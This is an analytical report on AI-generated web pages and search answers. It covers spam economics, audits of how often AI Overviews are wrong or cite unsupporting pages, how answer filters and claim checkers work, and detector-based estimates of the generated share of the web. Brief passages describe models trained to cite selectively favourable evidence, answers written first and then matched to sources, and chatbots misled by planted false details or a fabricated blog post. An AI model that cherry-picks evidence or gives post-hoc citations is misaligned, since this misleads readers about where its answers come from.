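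It also matters which other signals search engines rely on. Indig's examples were secure connections and signs of expertise for life insurance, and links within a site and machine-readable labels for furniture shops. The owner of a generated site can add all of these except expertise in minutes. Links from respected sites and a long record of returning visitors are harder to fake. Relying on those would keep out many generated pages, but it would also keep out a new blog by someone who knows a lot about lawns. Established sites would do well, and they could publish generated pages of their own. For rare queries, where no page has many links or clicks, the engine would still have to rely mostly on the text.

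When a search system answers questions directly and cites pages, publishers compete for citations instead of rank, so they still have a reason to shape their pages to suit the system. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models this competition as a game. Publishers write documents, a platform selects some of them to answer users' questions and credits their publishers, and publishers revise their documents to earn more credit. The system is stable when no publisher can do better by changing its own content while the others keep theirs the same. The model includes earlier models of publishers competing for rank as special cases.

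### The break-even point of a ten-cent page

How much filtering it would take to stop generated pages depends on what they cost and earn. As an illustration, suppose a page earns $10 from advertising per thousand visits, or one cent a visit. Demand Media reported similar figures of $10.03 per thousand page views in the first half of 2009 and $11.81 a year later. Visits and page views differ slightly because a visitor may view more than one page.

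If a page earns one cent per visit, a $100 article by a professional writer breaks even after 10,000 visits, a $15 content-farm article after 1,500, and a 10-cent generated page after 10.

Now add a page filter that stops some of the pages before anyone sees them. If a page would draw V visits when it ranks, earns r per visit and costs c, its owner makes money on average unless the filter stops at least this share of pages:

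share to stop = 1 − c / (V × r)

A page with 1,000 visits earns $10. If each page costs 10 cents to generate, the filter has to stop more than 99% of them to make the business lose money. An owner who generates 10,000 pages spends $1,000. If the filter stops 98%, the remaining 200 pages earn $2,000, twice what the owner spent. If it stops 99%, the remaining 100 pages earn $1,000 and the owner breaks even.

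| Cost of a page | Visits needed to break even | Share to stop if a ranked page draws 1,000 visits | Share to stop if it draws 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10,000 | None, it already loses money | None, it only breaks even |
| $15 | 1,500 | None, it already loses money | 85% |
| $1 | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| $0.10 | 10 | 99% | 99.9% |

A filter that was good enough against content farms can therefore fail against generated pages even if it still recognizes bad pages just as well. It also has to work quickly, because a page that gets ten visits before Google removes it has already covered its cost.

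The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every page the filter misses draws 1,000 visits. Most web pages draw very few. If only one unfiltered page in 50 ranks well and the others get no visitors, the average page gets 20 visits and earns 20 cents, and a filter that stops half of the pages removes the profit. If one in 100 ranks well, the business just breaks even with no filter. Indig's argument affects this calculation because pages that are all equally well written cannot all rank well.

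Competition between generated pages has a similar effect on profits, but it does not help the reader. A query that brings 1,000 visits is worth $10 in total, which is enough to pay for 100 ten-cent pages. Owners would stop adding pages at about that point, when no profit was left, but the results would already be full of generated pages. The $10 would never have covered a $15 article, so on small topics generated pages mostly displace pages that people wrote for other reasons, such as forum answers and hobbyists' blogs.

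The 10-cent figure is also doubtful, because it covers little more than the text. A site needs a web address and hosting, and if ranking depends on links, the owner may have to buy them. If the owner spends $5 on links for each page, the break-even point rises to about 500 visits, and the filter has to stop only about half of the pages. So search engines can make the business less attractive by relying on signals that cost money to fake, even if they cannot recognize generated text.

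The calculation also assumes that the filter judges each page separately, but Google can act against a whole site. If a filter recognizes only 5% of generated pages, it will still flag about 50 on a site with 1,000 of them. If that is enough for Google to remove the site, all 1,000 pages disappear from the search results. An owner can respond by spreading the pages over many small sites, but this raises the cost of each page. The example doesn't show how well filters can recognize generated text or how often they would punish human writers by mistake.

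Advertising companies could also reduce what a page earns. If the $10 per thousand visits fell to $1, a ten-cent page would need 100 visits to cover its cost, and a filter that stopped 90% of pages would be enough to remove the profit if the remaining pages got 1,000 visits each. Advertising companies were not doing this well in 2023. Boing Boing's *Crappy AI generated websites flourishing in search results* (2023) relayed a report by *MIT Technology Review* that more than 140 major brands were paying for ads on unreliable AI-written sites, probably without knowing it. Google had served 90% of the big-brand ads found on those sites, although its policy barred ads from pages of "spammy automatically generated content".

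Google takes a share of the money from ads it places on other people's sites, so it has some reason to tolerate such pages, but it also has a reason to remove them before they drive users away. In a 1998 passage that Luu quotes, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from users. Luu believes that the large search companies could afford to fight spam much harder and have chosen not to.

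Cutting off the ads would not affect every generated page. The site with the invented cold winter apparently wanted to sell snow removal, and a company that generates pages to sell its own weedkiller does not need advertising revenue. If it makes $20 on each sale, one sale covers the cost of 200 ten-cent pages.

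## How often generated answers are wrong, and what filtering them takes

A generated answer can be wrong, and it can cite pages that do not support it. These faults often occur separately, as when an answer gives the right opening date for a museum but none of its links mention the date. Audits usually measure only one of the two faults, and they use very different kinds of questions, so their error rates range from under 10% to over 50%.

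### Hard questions with known answers

The most widely quoted figures come from Oumi, an AI start-up that The New York Times asked to audit AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The queries came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test in which every question asks for a single fact and comes with the right answer. Between the two rounds Google upgraded the model behind its Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Times article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

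Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software ran each search in a browser, took a screenshot of the Overview, turned it into text and downloaded the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overview's answer with the known answer. HallOumi++, a model Oumi built to check claims, then judged whether the linked passages supported everything in the Overview. People at Oumi checked a small sample of both models' verdicts.

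As accuracy improved, the links supported the answers less often. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February had links that did not fully support them. Webb's breakdown shows that these are shares of all answers, and that the shares of correct answers are 42% and 60%. The figures cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi obtained a usable Overview and readable links in both rounds. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance even with 158 questions, but questions with readable links may not be typical. In the larger February set of 1,609 questions, 39% of Overviews were correct and fully supported, and another 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim.

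Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". It prefers a corrected version with about a quarter as many questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, so faulty answer keys can explain only part of the 9% error rate.

The objection about realistic searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the test harder than everyday searching. That difference also weakens the best-known claim in the Times article, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this calculation assumes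 that every search brings up an Overview and that every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ranked results. One of the errors suggests that ranked results might not always have helped. Google's Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the right year was 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Someone who opened those pages would have seen the conflict but might not have known which year was right.

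Other errors came from misreading good sources. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's site, which lists him, and still reported no record of his induction. A filter that compares answers with their sources could catch this error, but it might well accept the Marley date, because one of the cited pages gives 1987.

### Trending searches, one claim at a time

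In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) avoided artificial questions by using Google's trending queries. For 40 days from March 13, 2026, they collected these queries in 19 topics and ran them from a fresh browser in Virginia. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) returned an Overview. That is far below the 51.5% that Grossman and colleagues found for ordinary queries, probably because trending queries are often only two or three words long and about half of these were about sports. Queries phrased as questions returned an Overview 64.7% of the time.

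A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each Overview into single-fact claims. For example, an Overview about the American football draft became 13 claims, including one for the city and one for the start of each group of rounds. The model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
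| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels together account for the 11.0% of claims that lacked proper support. The sources conflicted with 4.1% of claims, but in a third of those cases they also conflicted with each other. One Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of the cited pages mentioned.

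The 11.0% is probably an overestimate for these queries. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media and video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim labeled unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them, so some correct forecasts counted as errors. Two people rechecked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98. But the step that split Overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews, so nobody checked those facts.

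On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of ranked results. The first three ranked links scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. Overviews with more credible sources were not much more faithful to them.

### Health and news

In the newest of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which each question has its own marking scheme written by doctors. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

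The researchers could compare about half of the statements in these Overviews with a cited page. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Using HallOumi, an earlier, public version of Oumi's checker, they found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the comparable statements. HallOumi is stricter than people, and after correcting for this they estimated 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

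GPT-4.1, using the doctors' marking schemes, gave the Overviews 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The accuracy score makes the Overviews look less accurate than they were, because 89% of the lost points were for omissions. On a general check, 93.4% of Overviews contained no factual error. But when the doctors had named a particular false or dangerous claim to watch for, 22.2% of Overviews made such a claim. One example was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. HealthBench questions average 44 words, much longer than a typical search, so the results may not apply to short searches such as "headache causes".

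Questions about recent news test whether a model can find answers it could not have learned in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 five-option questions from BBC reports in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots, usually within a day of the reports' publication. Average accuracy was 88.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Without web search, accuracy was 51% to 61%.

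When the researchers repeated one day's test without the answer options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Every chatbot did worst on Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, often because it found an English page on the same subject with different details. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

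NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and ordinary search engines with queries built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. So a ranked list is not always safer for readers than a generated answer, particularly when propagandists have worked to get their pages listed.

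### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Questions | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | SimpleQA | Answers that give the right fact | 91% |
| Webb | SimpleQA | Claims that the linked passages support | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claims that a cited page supports | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Cited statements that a cited page supports | About 57% |
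| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news, five options | Right choices | 88% |

The SimpleQA accuracy figure and the news figure measure whether answers are right, while the others measure whether a reader could confirm an answer by following its links.

The support figures also depend on how much of the source the checker sees. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that the links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. If the supporting sentence is in the next paragraph, Oumi counts the claim as unsupported and Xu and colleagues do not. The figures depend on the questions too. Trending searches are about events that many pages cover, whereas SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts and the health questions require detailed advice.

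In the trending searches, about one claim in nine was unsupported, but most Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The average Overview contained about 13 claims. If each had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only 22% of Overviews would have every claim supported. The actual share was 41.9%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers. Oumi found that 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

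### Choosing among several answers

These error rates are what remains after whatever answer filters the companies already run. The companies publish little about those filters, but two older research systems show how such filters can work.

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search Bing, follow links and save quotations, and then had it write an answer from the quotations. They trained it on about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers to the same question was better, and used most of these to train a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number.

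For each query, the system wrote 64 answers, scored them all and showed the one with the highest score. People preferred that answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time, and to an answer written by a person using the same browser 56% of the time. Writing 64 answers costs far more than writing one, which matters to a company that serves billions of queries.

People can prefer an answer that is wrong, so DeepMind evaluated its GopherCite model with a stricter measure. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the model support each answer with a quotation, and restricted its output so that the quotation had to match a retrieved page exactly. Raters counted an answer as good only if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to show it was true. On 115 factual questions, a single attempt was good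 50.4% of the time and the best of 64 was good 80.0% of the time. Answers and evidence that people had picked from Wikipedia were good 83.5% of the time. For questions that asked for an explanation, choosing the best of 16 attempts raised the share from 46.3% to 66.9%.

This gain is large but limited. If a model is right half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that all 64 are wrong is practically zero, so a perfect scoring model would find a good answer to every question. GopherCite still failed on a fifth of the questions. For some, the model probably made the same mistake in nearly every attempt, and for others the scoring model chose the wrong answer.

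### Checking each claim

Choosing the best candidate does not make it a good one. A claim checker looks inside the answer, with much the same method that the auditors used:

1. A model splits the answer into single facts and replaces words like "it" with the name of the thing, so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. Software collects the text of the pages that the answer cites.
3. A checking model compares each claim with that text and labels it as supported or not, sometimes with a confidence score.
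4. The system deletes the unsupported claims, looks for a better source, writes the answer again or withholds it.

Ready-made checking models are now available, including HallOumi, which Oumi released in April 2025. HallOumi++ also distinguishes embellishments and common knowledge from claims that a reader could infer from the source.

Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human judgement on 100 statements from health Overviews. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people found support for, and 3 of the 33 that people rejected. It therefore let few unsupported statements through, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the supported ones.

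How the system handles a rejected claim matters as much as the checker. In Oumi's February set, 842 of 1,472 correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A filter that withheld every such answer would lose 57% of the correct ones, often because of a side detail the user had not asked for. Deleting only the unsupported claims could save many of those answers, though some would lose the fact the user wanted.

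### Withholding weak answers

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when its best candidate's score fell below a fixed threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers among those it answered from 80% to 90% for factual questions and from 67% to 80% for questions asking for explanations.

A short formula shows what such a filter can achieve. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the filter accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of displayed answers that are right, called precision, is then

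precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A model that is right 85% of the time, as AI Overviews were in Oumi's October test, would give 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones to 1,000 queries. If a filter accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, users see 765 right answers and 30 wrong ones, a precision of 96% (765/795). The other 205 queries, about 20%, go unanswered, including 85 that the model had answered correctly.

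| p | s | f | Precision | Queries left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 96.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 99.0% | 22.8% |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 97.8% | 16.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 81.8% | 45.0% |

A better model raises both precision and the number of queries answered, while a better checker mainly raises precision. On hard questions, where the model is right only half the time, the same filter leaves nearly half of the queries unanswered, and nearly one in five of the displayed answers is wrong.

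The formula is easier to use as odds. A model that is right 85% of the time has odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favour. The filter multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 4.5 in the first row, and raises them to about 25 to 1. The odds must be 999 to 1 for only one answer in 1,000 to be wrong. With s still at 0.9, the filter would have to stop about 99.5% of the wrong answers (f of about 0.005).

Real filters have been much weaker than that. GopherCite's results on factual questions imply that its threshold accepted about 79% of the good answers and 35% of the bad ones, which multiplies the odds that an answer is good by only 2.25. HallOumi did better on single statements, accepting 76% of the supported ones and 9% of the unsupported ones. For the health Overviews, where about 57% of cited statements had support, it would raise that share to about 92% but reject 53% of the statements. The 9% figure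 comes from only 33 statements, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

A search engine loses less than a chatbot by withholding a generated answer, because the user still has the ranked results. Google already withholds Overviews it considers not good enough, and in the sample Xu and colleagues collected, only 7.5% of politics queries produced an Overview. But Google does not publish its thresholds, and it showed Overviews for nearly all the HealthBench questions. Agnoli and colleagues want it to withhold them when health questions are too complex or risky.

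### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The calculation uses a single value of f, but a filter may stop some kinds of wrong answers much better than others. Suppose 50 of the 150 wrong answers come from a misconception that the checker shares, and it accepts 90% of those and 20% of the other 100. Users now see 65 wrong answers instead of 30, and precision falls from 96% to 92%. If the checker shared every misconception, it would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so precision would be 85% again, and a tenth of the queries would go unanswered with no gain in precision.

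Using another company's model as the checker may not solve this. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from four companies tended to give similar wrong answers to the Hindi questions, apparently because they had found similar English pages. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, while English shipping sources gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbot used the English figure.

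A claim checker would have passed that answer because the page behind it supports it. The researchers classified 32.7% of the errors on news questions as this kind, in which the chatbot accurately reported a related page with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. So even a perfect comparison of answers with their sources would have missed about a third of the errors. To catch them, a checker would have to search again for pages that disagree.

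Generating more candidates can let more wrong answers past the checker. Suppose the model produces only wrong answers to a question, and the checker accepts each one with a probability of 20%. With one candidate, the user sees a wrong answer 20% of the time. With ten independent candidates, at least one gets through 89% of the time. Candidates are never fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, if a system keeps trying until an answer passes, the checker's error rate on single answers underestimates how often users will see a wrong one.

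Training has a similar effect. Nakano and colleagues warned that rewarding answers for references that people find convincing encourages a model to pick favourable evidence, even when the evidence as a whole contradicts the answer. Nakano's and Menick's teams both suggested debate as a remedy, with models looking for evidence for and against a claim. For the Marley museum, a model looking for evidence against the answer could have found the newspaper report from the day after the opening, which establishes the year it opened.

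### When the sources are wrong

Claim checkers also fail when the cited page is false or is not meant literally. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses with controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

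Current models rarely make mistakes this silly, but people can plant false sources on purpose. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first among technology journalists. A day later, Google's answer cited his invented win. Google's spokesman replied that most such examples are searches nobody would really make, and that its ranking protections block the overwhelming majority of spam. Those protections filter pages, so the reliability of an answer filter depends partly on them, and generated pages greatly increase the number of pages they must filter.

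Restricting answers to trusted sites would help keep out invented championships, but Menick and colleagues point out that no list of trusted sites covers everything people ask about, and that even Wikipedia contains errors.

In the health audit, how well an Overview's statements matched its sources was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness, and Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the others. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer largely from its training, or may write the answer first and then look for pages that fit. If so, citations are weak evidence of where an answer came from, and filtering by citation would not make answers more accurate. However, the measure of support was rough, and most of the lost points were for missing content, which checking the existing statements cannot detect.

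### Questions with no checkable answer

Some true statements are not supported by any sentence on any page. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To confirm it from quotations, a system would need a list of every president's occupations. Another of their examples is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". A current model with access to the articles could check this by writing a small program to count them, but a checker that looks for a matching passage would reject the claim.

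A question can also contain a false assumption. If someone asks why a minister resigned when the minister was dismissed, every detail in the answer might match a source without the answer correcting the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbot that was best at noticing false details was only second best at giving the right answer anyway, so a system needs both skills.

Advice and opinions are even harder to check. A checker can confirm that a mattress costs $900 and that a reviewer liked it, but not that it is the best one, because that depends on the buyer's back and budget. Xu and colleagues told their model to skip opinions, advice and recommendations when it split Overviews into claims, so their 11.0% figure excludes these parts of an answer, which are the parts users act on in many searches.

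Menick and colleagues also worried about disputed questions, where a model can find a good quotation for one side and present that side's answer as settled. A checker would accept the answer. To catch the problem, it would have to check whether the answer as a whole mentions the other side, and people who disagree about the question will often disagree about how much space the other side deserves.

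## How many generated pages reach the top of search results

Generated pages can crowd out other results only if people publish a lot of them and search engines rank them well. Researchers and marketing companies have measured both, mostly by running large samples of pages through detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes, and each study counts different pages, so estimates of the generated share range from 10% to 50%.

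### How much of the web is generated

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the largest sample in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, with 5.1 million pages covering January 2019 to August 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a new snapshot of the web about once a month. The researchers kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. They estimate that in August 2026, 23.6% of these pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That includes articles that a person wrote and then polished with a chatbot, so the group is broader than pages written mostly by a model.

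The share of generated pages among top search results rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. On .com sites it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% on American government and university sites.

Generated or edited text was also much less common on sites with a high PageRank, the score that Brin and Page built from links. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by this score. The top tier has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 11.6% of its pages contained generated or edited text. The lowest tier holds 90% of all sites, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages, and 27.5% of its pages contained such text. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase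 since the end of 2021.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector's raw count is wrong in two ways, because it flags some human writing and misses some generated text. If both error rates are known, simple algebra gives the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of generated pages caught − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues measured their detectors' false positive rates on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Hardly anyone was publishing generated text then, so they could treat nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In collections of text known to come from language models, it caught about 72.5% of fully generated English text, not counting texts from its own training data.

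Suppose the detector flags 25% of a set of English pages. The formula gives (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%, because in this set the detector misses more generated pages than it falsely flags. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that lets the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, type of site and link tier, and lets the error rates change once, after 2021.

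The estimate depends heavily on allowing the detector's error rates to change over time. If a detector flags more pages each year, people may be publishing more generated text, or the detector may be mistaking more human text for generated text, for instance because people have picked up chatbots' writing habits. The web pages alone are not enough to tell which. Keeping the error rates at their old level raised the estimate to 27.7%, but the fit was clearly worse. Letting the false positive rate vary freely in a small pilot lowered the final estimate to between 9% and 22%.

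A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to help because it works on a different principle, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had caught between 34% and 73% of the generated text in the test collections. The 24% figure therefore depends mostly on one detector. The pattern across sites is more robust. In all 15 versions of the calculation that included a time trend and a one-time change in error rates, the generated share rose steadily from the best-linked tier to the least-linked one, and the overall figure stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%.

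### Half of new articles, a quarter of all pages

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) seems to contradict this acceleration. Graphite, a marketing agency, grouped 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl by publication date. The share written mostly by a model reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

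Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as generated. They also missed less than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with recent models, but it made all of these from short summaries with one simple prompt. Graphite did not test the detectors on generated drafts that a person had edited.

Graphite measured the pages published each quarter, while Visokay and colleagues measured the whole archive, which includes many pages from before 2022. If half of new pages are generated and far fewer than half of existing ones are, the overall share keeps rising even when the share among new pages is flat. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the plateau among new pages as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened, but the plateau doesn't show that the overall share has stopped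 rising.

The speed of the rise is harder to explain. In one year, the overall share should grow by roughly the fraction of pages replaced, multiplied by the gap in generated share between new and existing pages. Since January 2025 the English share has averaged about 24% and risen by 10.8 points a year. With new pages at 50%, about two-fifths of the archive would have to be replaced every year to produce that rise, which is possible but fast. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with chatbots, or shops and small businesses may be catching up with the blogs and news sites that publish articles.

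The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also used Open Pangram and Common Crawl but reported a much lower figure, finding signs of generated text on 10% of English pages from July 2026. It counted pages differently, without correcting for missed pages or setting a minimum length. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted every page, so the choice of pages explains much of the gap but not all of it.

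The Pew Research Center's figure was about 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. According to its notes on method, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages may not be typical.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Any generated or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | Any generated or AI-edited text | 33% |
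| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | Significant signs of generated text | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of generated text | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Most of the text | 50% |

### What ranks

If Google sampled the web evenly, generated pages would make up about the same share of its results as of the web. Two marketing companies have looked at Google's actual results.

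Ahrefs, which sells SEO software including a detector of generated text, collected the first ten results for 100,000 queries in June 2026 and ran its detector on the 150,000 pages for which it had enough text (Law, 2026, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*). The detector classified 9.0% of pages in the top three positions as at least 80% generated, including 5.3% as entirely generated, and more than half as less than 20% generated. The share of pages that were at least 80% generated rose from 8.4% in first place to 11.7% in tenth.

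In a separate sample, Google had indexed 49% of pages with little generated text and 40% of pages that were at least 80% generated. Pages with low or moderate amounts of generated text also appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with a lot of it.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* uses data from June 2025. Graphite collected the articles from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 queries. Its detector labeled 14% of them as mostly generated, but only 7% of those ranked first. Graphite also asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 1,000 questions and found that 18% of the articles they cited were mostly generated.

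Graphite puts this detector's false positive rate at 4.2% and its false negative rate at 0.6%. If those rates hold for ranking articles, the correction formula turns 14% into about 10%, the chatbots' 18% into about 14%, and the 7% in first place into about 3%. False positives distort low shares the most, so more than half of the first-place articles flagged as generated may have been written by people. Ahrefs gives no error rates for its detector, so nobody can correct its figures this way.

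Both companies find a smaller share of generated pages near the top of the results than further down, and a much smaller share than the half that Graphite finds among new articles. Comparing these figures with the supply of generated text is risky, though, because Google's results contain many old pages and the studies count differently. Ahrefs counted a page as heavily generated only at 80% or more, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted any text edited with AI.

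### Two thousand articles on twenty new sites

Surveys of ranking pages leave out the pages that failed to rank. *How AI-generated content performs in search* (Khromova, 2026) reports a trial by SE Ranking, another seller of SEO software, that followed generated pages from the day of publication. In November 2024 the company bought 20 new domains, each for a different subject such as pets, law or travel. It published 100 articles on each, all answering "how to" queries that few people search for. SE Ranking's own AI Writer produced the articles in one click, and nobody edited them, added images or built links.

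Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days, and at that point 28% ranked somewhere in the first 100 results. Around February 3, 2025, that share dropped to 3%. The monthly averages, worked out from the company's running totals, show the effect on visits:

| Time since publication | Impressions per month | Clicks per month |
|---|---|---|
| First 2.5 months | 211,000 | 313 |
| 2.5 to 6 months | 51,000 | 80 |
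| 6 to 16 months | 39,000 | 32 |

After 16 months, the 2,000 articles had received a total of 1,381 clicks, or less than one each. A page that costs ten cents needs ten visits to break even. Two-thirds of the articles were still in the index, but almost nobody saw them.

Khromova thinks Google tested the pages on users for the first months and then ranked them lower. The trial cannot confirm this, because it had no comparison sites with articles written by people. A new site with no links, no images and 100 articles published within two days might rank poorly even if people had written the articles.

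The company also drafted six articles with the same tool, had staff revise them, and published them on its own established blog. They drew more than 2,300 clicks in about a year. By July 2025, three ranked in Google's top ten and AI Overviews cited four. One article, on the difference between dashboards and reports, got 1,661 clicks, more than all 2,000 articles on the new sites combined. Because the six articles were both edited by people and published on a well-known site, the trial does not show which of the two helped.

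The pages also partly recovered from the collapse. Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, an account of the trial by SE Ranking's marketing chief, reports that the share of pages in the first 100 results rose from 3% to 20% after Google updated its spam filters in August 2025. He also reports that impressions of the older articles jumped when the company added new generated articles to eight of the sites in March 2026. On one site, they rose from 458 in February to 7,750 in March. He thinks new articles may signal to Google that a site is active, and he expects the effect to be temporary.

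Other people in the trade, including the SEO consultant Lily Ray in *It Works Until It Doesn't*, describe the same rise and fall on commercial sites and call the resulting traffic graph "Mount AI". Ray has monitored more than 220 sites known to use AI content tools. Law saw no such drop in Ahrefs' data, where impressions of heavily generated pages stayed low but steady over two periods of about half a year each. Both observations can be true, because an average over thousands of pages can stay level while individual sites rise and fall at different times.

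### A penalty, or poor pages on weak sites

Google says it does not object to generated text itself, only to pages made mainly to manipulate rankings. Law's data fit that statement. Ahrefs found only a gradual slope, whereas if Google detected and demoted generated text, one would expect a sharp drop somewhere, for example between half-generated and fully generated pages. Law attributes the slope mostly to quality, because companies that publish generated articles in bulk tend to repeat common knowledge and leave out links, images and first-hand experience.

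The link tiers suggest another explanation, since Google favors sites with many good links and those sites publish the least generated text. The 9% that Ahrefs found in the top three is close to the 11.6% on the best-linked sites, though the two studies used different definitions. A system that ranked pages only by their links, without checking whether the text was generated, would still put fewer generated pages at the top.

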